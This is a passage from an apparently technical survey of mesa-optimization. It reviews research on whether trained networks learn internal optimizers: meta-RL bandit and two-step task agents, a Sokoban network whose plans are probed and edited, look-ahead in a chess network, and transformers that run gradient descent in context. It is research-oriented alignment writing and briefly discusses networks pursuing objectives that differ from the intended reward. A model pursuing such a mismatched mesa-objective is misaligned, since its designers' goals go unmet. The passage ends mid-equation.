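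The trained network can also sacrifice reward for information. Another of the 2016 experiments had eleven arms and five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but its exact payout showed which arm paid 5. The network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the arm that paid 5. This earns 20.55 on average, whereas trying the other ten arms one by one until one pays 5 earns 11.

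### What the rule assumes

In some of the bandit tasks, the two arms' probabilities always added up to 1. Networks trained on these did about as well as Gittins on similar tasks, but they did worse on independent arms than a network trained on independent arms. A learner that relies on the sum can treat every win on the left arm as evidence against the right one, which misleads it when the arms are independent. If the arms pay 60% and 90% of the time and it starts with the 60% arm, it wins more often than it loses, so its estimates favor that arm and it will usually stay there.

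The learner in this example still responds to reward as it did in training. It fails because it assumes something false about the world, not because it has the wrong objective. The false assumption resembles the ball-throwing agent's fixed margin, which also worked on the training tasks and failed elsewhere.

A mismatch of objectives is also possible. During training, the network received as input the same reward that the training algorithm used, so a rule that follows the input scores as well as one that follows what the designers meant to reward. In the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding a version of the network a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and artificially raising or lowering it. With the weights frozen, the network's preferences shifted with the altered signal. The experiment was meant to simulate the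 effects of manipulating dopamine in animals, but it also shows that the input signal drives the learned rule. It doesn't show that the network represents an objective and searches for actions that achieve it.

### The two-step task

The evidence for planning comes from a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish two kinds of reinforcement learning. *Model-free* learning stores how much reward each action has produced. *Model-based* learning stores what each action leads to and uses that to work out the best action at the time of each choice.

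In the 2016 version, each trial starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to room 1 with probability 0.75 and to room 2 with probability 0.25, and for B the probabilities are reversed. One room gives a reward 90% of the time, the other 10%. The better room changes from episode to episode, but the transition probabilities never change.

Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent chooses A, ends up in room 2, where A rarely leads, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because room 2 seems good and B usually leads there. If there was no reward in room 2, the model-free learner becomes less likely to choose A, and the model-based learner less likely to choose B. Neuroscientists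 therefore look at *stay probabilities*, which show how often an agent repeats its choice after each combination of transition and reward. They usually infer model-free learning if reward makes repetition more likely regardless of the transition, and model-based learning if the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition.

The network's choices followed the model-based pattern, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free. In 2018 Wang and colleagues also reported that the network's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free one.

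### The same choices from a running count

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that stay probabilities alone can't establish that an agent is model-based. They simulated several agents on variants of the task. One, called "reward-as-cue", learned what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the last trial: choose A after a reward in room 1 or no reward in room 2, and choose B after a reward in room 2 or no reward in room 1. It used model-free learning and never predicted where an action would lead, but its stay probabilities had the model-based pattern.

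This agent can be distinguished from a model-based learner because it only takes account of the last trial. In the 2018 experiment, the network's choices also depended on several earlier trials, as expected of model-based learning. But Akam and colleagues also built a "latent-state" agent, which estimates which room is currently the good one and always makes the same choice given the same estimate. Its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way as a planner's.

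For the 2016 version of the task, the estimate can be a single whole number c. Start at zero. Add 1 for every reward in room 1 and every failure in room 2, and subtract 1 for every reward in room 2 and every failure in room 1. Each result is nine times as likely if one room is good as if the other is, so the odds that room 1 is the good one are

$$\frac{P(\text{room 1 is good})}{P(\text{room 2 is good})} = 9^{\,c}$$

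The agent chooses A if c is positive and B if it is negative. After a single reward in room 2, c is −1, so it chooses B.

A planner with the same information takes more steps. It assigns a 90% probability to room 2 being good, so it expects 0.82 from room 2 and 0.18 from room 1. It then weights these by the transition probabilities, gets 0.34 for A and 0.66 for B, and also chooses B. The two agents choose the same action for every value of c, because A is better exactly when room 1 is more likely to be good. Both play optimally, and no amount of data on their choices could tell them apart.

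The count requires no model of where the actions lead. The transitions never change, so training can build the link from "room 1 is good" to "choose A" into the weights. Wang and colleagues knew about this problem. They write in the 2016 paper that they suspect their network may rely on a good state representation rather than tree search.

Training also gives no reason to expect a planner here. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version of the task, an ordinary model-free agent received a reward on 59.4% of trials and a model-based agent on 64.9%. The latent-state agent did not differ significantly from the model-based one, so training that only scores reward would not favor one over the other. In the original version of the task, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed by simulation in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that planning brings no gain in performance.

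The middle level may not be an optimizer either. Adding and subtracting 1 counts as learning because the agent's choices improve with experience, but the agent never compares candidate policies. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a meta-trained network as an approximation to the best possible policy for its family of tasks, which learns simply by passing each new observation through the network. On that account, the learned rule is itself amortized computation. Under the strict definition, this case might therefore contain only one optimizer, the algorithm that the programmers wrote.

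### Looking inside the network

*What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Li and Mattar, 2022) examined the activity of recurrent networks trained on the task. The activity fell into groups according to the last room and reward. Within each group it lay along a curve, and the position on the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. The paper also fitted several kinds of model to the networks' choice probabilities. Only a latent-state model matched these probabilities trial by trial, and the networks came closer to it with more training.

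This is evidence against a planner, but it doesn't rule out every kind. The usual model-based agent, such as the one Akam and colleagues simulated, keeps a separate value for each room and updates it gradually. A planner that instead kept the count c would make the same choices as the latent-state agent, so a good fit to those choices can't distinguish between the two.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out whether the network represents the room to which each action is likely to lead, and does so before it chooses. They would then have to change that representation, for example so that A appears to lead to room 2, without changing the estimate of which room is good. A planner's choice should flip. The choice of a network that relies on a count shouldn't, because it doesn't use any such prediction. Finding the representation would not be enough on its own, since a network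 can contain information that plays no part in its choices. (Researchers have made this kind of intervention on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, with more favorable results for planning.)

A better behavioral test would at least narrow the possible explanations. Akam and colleagues suggested reversing the transition probabilities from time to time, so that the good room no longer indicates the good action. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used such a task. A single count is not enough when the probabilities reverse. But a network trained on reversals could keep a second count, for which action leads where, and choose A whenever the two counts have the same sign, which is still a fixed mapping, though a larger one. Behavior becomes more persuasive evidence of planning as the number of possible situations grows, because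 storing an answer for each one becomes less practical. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, a standard planning method.

### Transformers that learn from rewards in their input

Transformers can do something similar without a recurrent memory. Their input, called the context, includes the record of earlier actions and rewards, and their choices improve as this record gets longer, even though their weights are frozen. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

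*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for one piece of a learning rule inside a language model. While Llama 3 70B performed three simple reinforcement-learning tasks, its internal activity contained quantities that closely matched temporal-difference errors, the corrections that many reinforcement-learning algorithms make to their estimates of future reward. Changing these quantities affected the model's later estimates as one would expect if it used them. The model had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. A network that stores estimates and repeatedly corrects them is more plausibly an optimizer than one that counts, since gradient descent also improves a single candidate step by step. Still, this kind of correction is the standard example of model-free learning and involves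 no planning.

Which rule transformers learn was still a research question in 2026. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines one candidate, posterior sampling, which is the general form of Thompson sampling. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses mathematical proof. Proving that a transformer can run an algorithm helps researchers know what to look for, but a particular trained network may do something else. Transformers do plan in context when engineers build planning in. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) had a transformer learn how its environment behaves and simulate possible outcomes before acting. They report that it needed far fewer interactions than methods without planning. As with Meta's planner, people designed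 the planning step.

Fang and Rajan (2025) look most closely at a mechanism in *From Memories to Maps*. They trained a small, three-layer transformer on grids and branching mazes. Its input was a record of another agent's exploration followed by a current position, and it had to output the best move. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained it on the correct moves rather than by reinforcement. On new grids, it often went straight to the goal when the record contained only one reward. It took a shortcut that was not in the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

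Fang and Rajan looked for the steps of a plan inside the network and didn't find them, though an observer might well take its behavior for planning. When they stopped the network from consulting its memories of the places between its current position and the goal, it still chose correctly. In the grids, it seems to work out coordinates for each place and move in the direction of the goal without choosing a route. They also tested for ordinary model-free learning. In the mazes, they could read off reliable estimates of future reward only within two or three steps of the goal, which is too short a range to guide the whole journey.

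The mazes complicate this conclusion, because only 6 of the 127 positions require a turn to the left or right. Everywhere else the best move is back toward the entrance or, at the goal, to stay. The network appears to mark the memories that lie on the path between entrance and goal, starting near the goal and connecting one remembered move to the next. When it has to choose, it checks whether its position is on the marked path. It does the marking while it processes the record, before it receives the current position, so a test that looks for planning only at the moment of choice would miss this part of the route-finding. But tracing a path backward in a maze with only one route to the goal doesn't require comparing alternatives, and Fang and Rajan did not find the network scoring any.

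## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

In the two-step task, a running count could substitute for a plan. Sokoban has no such shortcut. It is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled board until every box is on a target. Most of the research uses a version with an open area of 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets, which has too many possible arrangements for a network to store a good move for each one.

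The player can push boxes but not pull them, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand where the wall is to push it out. Unless that corner is a target, the puzzle is lost. Other fatal pushes look like progress. Suppose there is a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a reward, but it also blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the other box.

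### A network with no built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban puzzles. Its memory has the same shape as the board. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers on neighboring squares and a summary of the whole board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

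The network has no separate world model and no search routine. A model-free algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the reward, which was 10 for finishing a puzzle, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of puzzles it had not seen. Networks with some planning structure built in did worse. One that simulates future moves solved 84%, one modeled on tree search solved 57%, and one modeled on dynamic programming solved 56%.

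Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. The network lost only 3.5% of its performance when they raised the number of boxes to seven. When they gave it extra computing time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The strict definition of an optimizer excludes such a network if it does no internal search.

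### Reading a plan from the network's activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design, which solved 97.3% of unseen puzzles. They looked for plans inside it and guessed that it might store, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value would be "never" if the agent will not make that move.

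To test this, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's activity. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. Most squares never hold a box, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most of the true cases with few false alarms.

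In the middle layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own movements. Probes given the same square of the board instead of the network's activity scored at most 0.31 for box pushes and 0.23 for movements. This comparison is a little unfair to the board probes, because a single square contains no information about its surroundings. When both kinds of probe were given a patch of 3 by 3 squares, the probes of the network's activity still scored at least 0.93 for box pushes, while the board probes scored at most 0.42.

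The network's plan seems to be more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves. Probes for the action two steps ahead, three steps ahead and so on did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The plan can reach quite far ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy.

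### How the plan grows and changes

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after successive ticks and saw several paths of arrows grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the paths met. Programmers call this bidirectional search, and it can be very efficient because each side covers only part of the distance.

Some of the early paths were wrong and later disappeared. In one puzzle, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor toward a target. The box would have blocked the agent from reaching the other side, where it had to push from next. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other puzzles, two paths first led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target.

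The researchers also changed the walls during play. In all five examples they show where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to it in only three of five examples. They suspect that the network marks some routes as complete and stops working on them. These are selected examples on handmade boards, so they show that the network can change its plans but not how often it does.

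The corridor puzzle gives a more systematic test. If a path has to grow back from the far end before the network can represent that the entrance must stay open, longer corridors should require more computation. Bush and colleagues built 80 such puzzles for each of several corridor lengths and varied how many steps the agent had to wait before its first move. The network solved at least half of the puzzles with 2-square corridors without waiting, but needed two waiting steps to do so with 10 squares and three with 14. In the 14-square examples, the map at first contained the fatal push, and it changed once the path from the far end had reached the entrance.

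More computation helps the Sokoban network, as it did the ball-throwing agent's predictor, and during training the network had already learned a way to get more. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained the network with a small bonus for standing still, it stood more and circled less, but the total time spent on the two stayed the same. This suggests that it circles to gain time. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, similar to the gain in 2019.

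### Changing the plan to change the behavior

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the plan that the probes read out by trying to replace that plan. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or long route to its target. Without interference, the agent always chose the short way.

A probe's weights for one answer, such as "left", form a vector *w* of 32 numbers. If *g* is the network's activity at a square, the intervention is simply

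$$g' = g + w$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They used random vectors of similar size as a control.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
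| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, so the 56.2% in the first layer is weaker evidence than it looks, but the third-layer result is strong evidence. Interventions could also help the agent. Adding the arrows that a longer search would have produced let it solve corridor puzzles that it always failed without waiting.

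On ordinary hard puzzles the effects were smaller. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own movements the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They had changed the plan at only one square, so the rest of it still conflicted with the new direction.

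### The mechanism in the weights

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), no longer needed probes. It examined what the 32 numbers per square in each layer represent. Each number belongs to a channel, which holds one value for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of the plan, and the researchers call these *path channels*. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will be pushed right, and other channels represent the agent's moves in the same way.

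When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3%.

According to the study, the paths grow from both the box and the target. For example, if a box is on square 2 of a row and the target is on square 6, the agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the "right" channel first becomes active at square 2, because of the box, and at square 5, because of the target. Small sets of weights called *plan extension kernels* then spread the activity forward from square 2 to square 3 and back from square 5 to square 4, which completes the path.

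If there is a wall on square 4, the channel takes a negative value there, and the same kernels spread this value back along the path. This erases the path's last steps and lets another path emerge. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. The kernels that continue a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. This bias makes sense in Sokoban because the agent has to walk at least two extra steps around a box before pushing it in a new direction.

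Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. They also used their account to improve the original network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer wall. On much larger boards, the long paths in its plans faded. After they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 puzzle.

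### Is this an optimizer?

The strict definition requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. The network clearly has partial paths to search through. It also discards some of them because of where they would lead, and no one has found the network that plays the two-step task doing this.

It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The competition between paths that they described a year later is a kind of comparison, but only between pieces of paths, and nobody has shown that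 the network ranks complete plans.

That alone doesn't disqualify it, since gradient descent doesn't rank complete alternatives either. But gradient descent has an explicit objective, and the Sokoban network may not. Bush and colleagues describe its goal of connecting boxes to targets as implicit. Some channels mark where the targets are, but a system can represent those locations without scoring anything. The closest thing to a score is the strength of a path's activity, which rises with every extension and falls at walls. If that counts, the mesa-objective is roughly "an open path from each box to a target of its own, with few turns", and it is spread over the weights of many kernels.

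The whole mechanism can be accurately described as a set of spatial heuristics and still be a search, because simple rules that run repeatedly can add up to one. For example, a textbook program can find the shortest way through a maze with a single local rule: each square takes the lowest number among its open neighbors and adds one. The network's rules still work with added walls, on larger boards and even on boards without an agent, where ready-made responses to familiar positions would be of little use. This is evidence that the rules add up to a search, which makes the network a good candidate for a mesa-optimizer on a reasonable reading of "explicitly represented", though not on the strictest one.

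In these studies, the network usually failed because it moved before its plan was ready, and none of its failures needs a wrong goal to explain it. That is reassuring about this network, but it is a weak test of inner alignment, because the goal of connecting boxes to targets coincides with the rewarded outcome on nearly all of these boards.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the board fits onto the network's memory and the network can repeat the same step many times. Chess is a harder case. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, includes a transformer that proposes a move in a single pass through its layers, without the engine's usual tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this transformer represents future moves.

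They found three kinds of evidence that the network looks ahead. When they altered its activity on individual squares, the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, connected the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. And a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They tested only puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead and in which the network finds a single best line, so they showed that look-ahead occurs, but not that the network relies on it in most positions.

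Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this result to positions up to seven moves ahead and found that the network's look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. He also reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which makes its behavior more like search. The network uses similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, which weakens the argument that a transformer has no room for a repeated search step, at least for searches this short.

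A network can do useful computation internally and still choose a bad move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network it studies "forgets", meaning that a correct solution gets lost. It attributes this to learned priors that override look-ahead, rather than to a failure of look-ahead itself. This failure differs from the Sokoban network's because more search time would not help if the rest of the network overrides the result.

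### Is there a second level?

Each network discussed so far contains at most one learned optimizer. The Sokoban network might contain a second, because it plans both routes for the boxes and paths for the agent. A box's route works only if the agent can reach the correct side of the box before each push. A program could check this by searching for a path for the agent every time it considers a push, and that search would be a called optimizer.

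Bush and colleagues have some evidence that the network plans for the boxes and the agent differently. It seems to plan the box routes first and then fill in the agent's movements. When the researchers stopped adding "never" along the short way, they lost much more control over the agent's path than over the boxes. In the corridor puzzles, arrows for the agent worked well in the second layer, while arrows for the box did no better there than random vectors. The box arrows were much more successful in the third layer. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at or just after the second layer.

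This suggests a division of labor, but not one search running another. Both maps develop during the same ticks, and each could simply influence the other. To show nesting, researchers would have to find that the network evaluates a box route by starting a search for the agent's path, and that changing the result of this inner search changes which box route the network chooses.

Researchers can also add a higher level themselves. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) starts with a model trained to predict the next element of a sequence. Further training with reinforcement learning normally makes such a model explore by varying one output at a time, which works badly if a reward comes only after many correct steps. Suppose an agent has to visit three places in order, each ten moves away, and has four possible moves at every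 step. If only one route works, random moves find it about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. If the agent instead chose at random among five skills, each of which took it to a different place, it would succeed about once in 125 attempts.

The researchers added a second network that learns to produce such skills. Its outputs, called internal controllers, change the activity inside the first model so that it carries out a sequence of actions, and the controllers also learn when to stop. Reinforcement learning then trains the choice of controllers rather than the choice of single outputs. This method, called internal RL, learned from rare rewards in cases where the standard method failed.

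Training discovered the skills and how long each lasts, but people decided to add a higher level, built the network for it and chose where it would act on the lower one. Neither level has to search at run time, since amortized computation could be enough for both. A hierarchy of control is therefore not yet a hierarchy of optimizers. It could become one if the lower model planned as the Sokoban network does and the controller set the goal of its search. A badly chosen controller would then give a competent planner the wrong goal.

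## Transformers that solve a fitting problem while predicting

The Sokoban network may have an objective, but nobody has found a number inside it that clearly measures how good its plans are. For some small transformers, researchers can write the objective in one line. These networks fit a simple model to the numbers they have received so far and use that model to predict the next number.

Solving a fitting problem while predicting is a form of in-context learning. If you give a language model three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it will usually answer in French, although its weights haven't changed. The recurrent network that learned its own reinforcement-learning algorithm also improved with frozen weights, but it learned from rewards, whereas here the context contains the correct answers.

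### A regression step inside an attention layer

Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. A simple model says that each output is the input times some weight w. Its squared error on the two pairs is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2 - w)^2 + (4 - 2w)^2\right]$$

Gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the error is 10. The slope there is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so one update with a step size of 0.2 moves w to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The error is now zero, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

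An attention layer can get the same answer. It computes a *key* and a *value* for each item in the context, and a *query* for the current item. It multiplies the query by each key to get a measure of similarity, and adds up the values in proportion to these similarities. Most transformers first pass the similarities through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. *Linear attention* leaves this out. If the keys are the inputs, the values are the outputs and the query is 3, the layer computes

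$$0.2 \times \left[2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\right] = 0.2 \times 30 = 6$$

Gradient descent adds up the pairs and then multiplies by 3, whereas the layer multiplies by 3 before adding. Both give the same result, but the fitted weight of 2 never appears as a separate number in the layer. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes weights that make a single linear attention layer perform a step of gradient descent, and reports that training attention-only networks produces matching weights.

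A single step is a weak example of optimization, because the layer evaluates one fixed formula that could equally well be described as a sum of remembered outputs weighted by similarity. A network that improves its fit over several steps is a stronger example.

### Preconditioning

The step size of 0.2 was exactly right because the squares of the two inputs add up to 5, and 0.2 is 1/5. With the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the same step size would have given w = 0.2 × 40 = 8 and a prediction of 24. When the inputs are vectors, they may vary a lot in one direction and little in another, and then no single step size suits both directions.

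*Preconditioning* rescales the problem so that one step size works in every direction. In the example with single numbers, it divides the query by 5. The query becomes 0.6, and the result is 10 × 0.6 = 6. With the larger inputs, the divisor is 20 and the query becomes 0.15, so the result is again 40 × 0.15 = 6.

For vectors, the division requires inverting a matrix, which a linear attention layer can't do directly. But several layers can approach the result step by step. To find the z for which 5z = 3, start at zero and repeat

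$$z_{\text{new}} = z + 0.1\,(3 - 5z)$$

This gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on toward 0.6. The term 5z is also a sum over the context, 1×(1×z) + 2×(2×z), so a linear attention layer can compute it with the inputs as both keys and values. Each layer can therefore carry out one repetition, and a final layer can take the gradient step.

### What trained transformers compute

To find out whether training produces such an algorithm, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on synthetic sequences of vectors. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the networks couldn't do well by memorizing one. Their only training objective was to predict the next vector. The researchers suspected that the networks would fit a matrix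 Φ to the sequence so far by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2$$

where s stands for the vectors in the sequence. This is the mesa-objective, and it has the same form as the error in the example.

Fitting requires pairs of inputs and outputs, but the sequence supplies one vector at a time. The first layer of the trained networks forms these pairs by copying the previous vector into the current position. A linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from that layer's output. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, a good prediction required several past vectors, and the first layer copied several.

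The evidence is strongest for networks that had a single linear attention layer and were given the pairs ready-made. Their weights visibly matched the construction, and their error equaled that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point.

Deeper networks are harder to interpret. The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost nothing, but the resulting formula was still hard to understand. So they probed for two quantities that the hand-built algorithm would produce: the next vector and the preconditioned input (z in the example). Both became easier to decode in later layers and with longer contexts, including in full transformers with softmax.

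The researchers then compared how prediction errors fell as the context grew. Errors for transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the hand-built algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more impressive. In another test, they replaced softmax layers with linear ones, one at a time. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer, where softmax helps with copying.

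These results also count against a simpler explanation, in which the network finds the most similar earlier vector and repeats what came after it. That method gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, while a linear fit hardly does. Still, the matching errors and successful probes don't prove that a deep network runs this algorithm. A stronger test would be to change the internal z and check that the prediction changes accordingly, like the test of the Sokoban network's plans.

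### One solver or two?

Each part of the hand-built algorithm minimizes something. In the example, the repetitions minimize 5z²/2 − 3z, and the gradient step reduces the error of the fit. The algorithm could be one optimizer running inside another.

The algorithm is better seen as a single optimizer that works in stages, with the query multiplied in early, because ordinary gradient descent on w produces the same predictions. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so its predictions for the query 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The preconditioning method gets the same three predictions by multiplying 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 by 10. The two methods also agree for vectors, as long as both start from zero and use the same step sizes.

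Von Oswald and colleagues had a practical reason for this order. Because each position in their transformers can use only earlier positions, a stack of layers that each take a plain gradient step gives a biased and probably slower method. The trained networks seem to mix the two parts anyway, since the probes for both improved over the same layers.

A nested version would take many outer steps and run a new inner solve for each. Some methods for fitting curved models do this because the right rescaling changes after every step. The linear fit needs only one rescaling, so these networks contain at most one learned optimizer, below the training process that produced it. The fitting procedure is still a good candidate for a learned optimizer because its objective is known, training found the procedure, and the deeper networks appear to improve the fit from layer to layer.

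### Wrong pairs and wrong step sizes

The first layer's copying suits sequences in which each vector depends on the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained networks sequences of separate input-output pairs, with each input followed by its output. The networks improved with more pairs, but less than they could have, because they also paired each output with the next input, which was unrelated to it.

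In the example, the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. The network would fit the correct pairs 1→2 and 2→4, but also the incorrect pairs 2→2 and 4→3. The best weight for all four is 26/25, so even a perfect solver would predict about 3.1 for the input 3, instead of 6. The inner optimizer minimizes its loss correctly, but on the wrong data. Adding a trained separator between the pairs improved the results considerably.

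A bad step size can also make the prediction inaccurate. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a single linear attention layer mathematically. Their sequences behave like a set of clock hands, each with its own length, that turn by a fixed angle at every step. The angles and starting values vary between sequences. If the starting values are independent, average zero and have finite moments (the averages of their powers are all finite), the trained layer takes exactly one gradient step, starting from zero. The proof also assumes a convenient pattern in the initial weights, but simulations with random initial weights gave the same test results.

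However, that one step may predict badly. When the starting values follow a normal distribution and the context is long, the layer gets the direction of each hand right, but the predicted length is on average only a fifth of the true length, and more context doesn't help.

The reason is the fixed step size. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1, the layer multiplies the correct prediction for a hand of length r by about r²/5. Its prediction is therefore about a fifth of the correct size for a hand of length 1, and almost twice the correct size for a hand of length 3. Training results in such a small step because overshooting on the rare long hands adds a lot of squared error. If the only nonzero hand always has the same length, one step size is right for every sequence, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer then learns to predict correctly.

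They also examined sequences that all start with a vector of ones. Training on these sequences generally doesn't lead to plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it leads to a preconditioned gradient step instead. So the algorithm that training finds depends on the distribution of the data, even with one layer and very simple data.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text also learn from their context in this way. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B and found several reasons to doubt it.

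Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed with the order of the examples in its context. Order affected its answers more than it affected those of models fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order.

This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but the network could still be solving a fitting problem internally. The network that makes wrong pairs would also be sensitive to order, because the layer that prepares the solver's data depends on order even though the solver doesn't. If the example pairs come in the order 2, 4, 1, 2 and then 3, it fits 2→4, 4→1, 1→2 and 2→3, and predicts 2.4 instead of 3.1.

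Another doubt is that the known construction would make more than 99.99% of the key and query weights zero in a model of LLaMA's size, and the real weights are far less sparse. This is good evidence against that construction, but a network could do the same computation with its internal quantities mixed together, and its weights would then look dense.

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. The two ranked likely next words differently, and fine-tuning usually did worse. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. They also tried fine-tuning only one part of a single layer, in case the inner model was located there, but couldn't test every part. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

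Researchers later found temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B, which suggests that a pretrained model can correct its estimates in context, but with a different learning rule from regression.

### Networks with a built-in solver

Engineers can also build the fit into the network. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced the attention layers of a language model with layers that solve a regression problem at every position:

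$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \zeta_{tt'} \left\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \right\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top\right)$$

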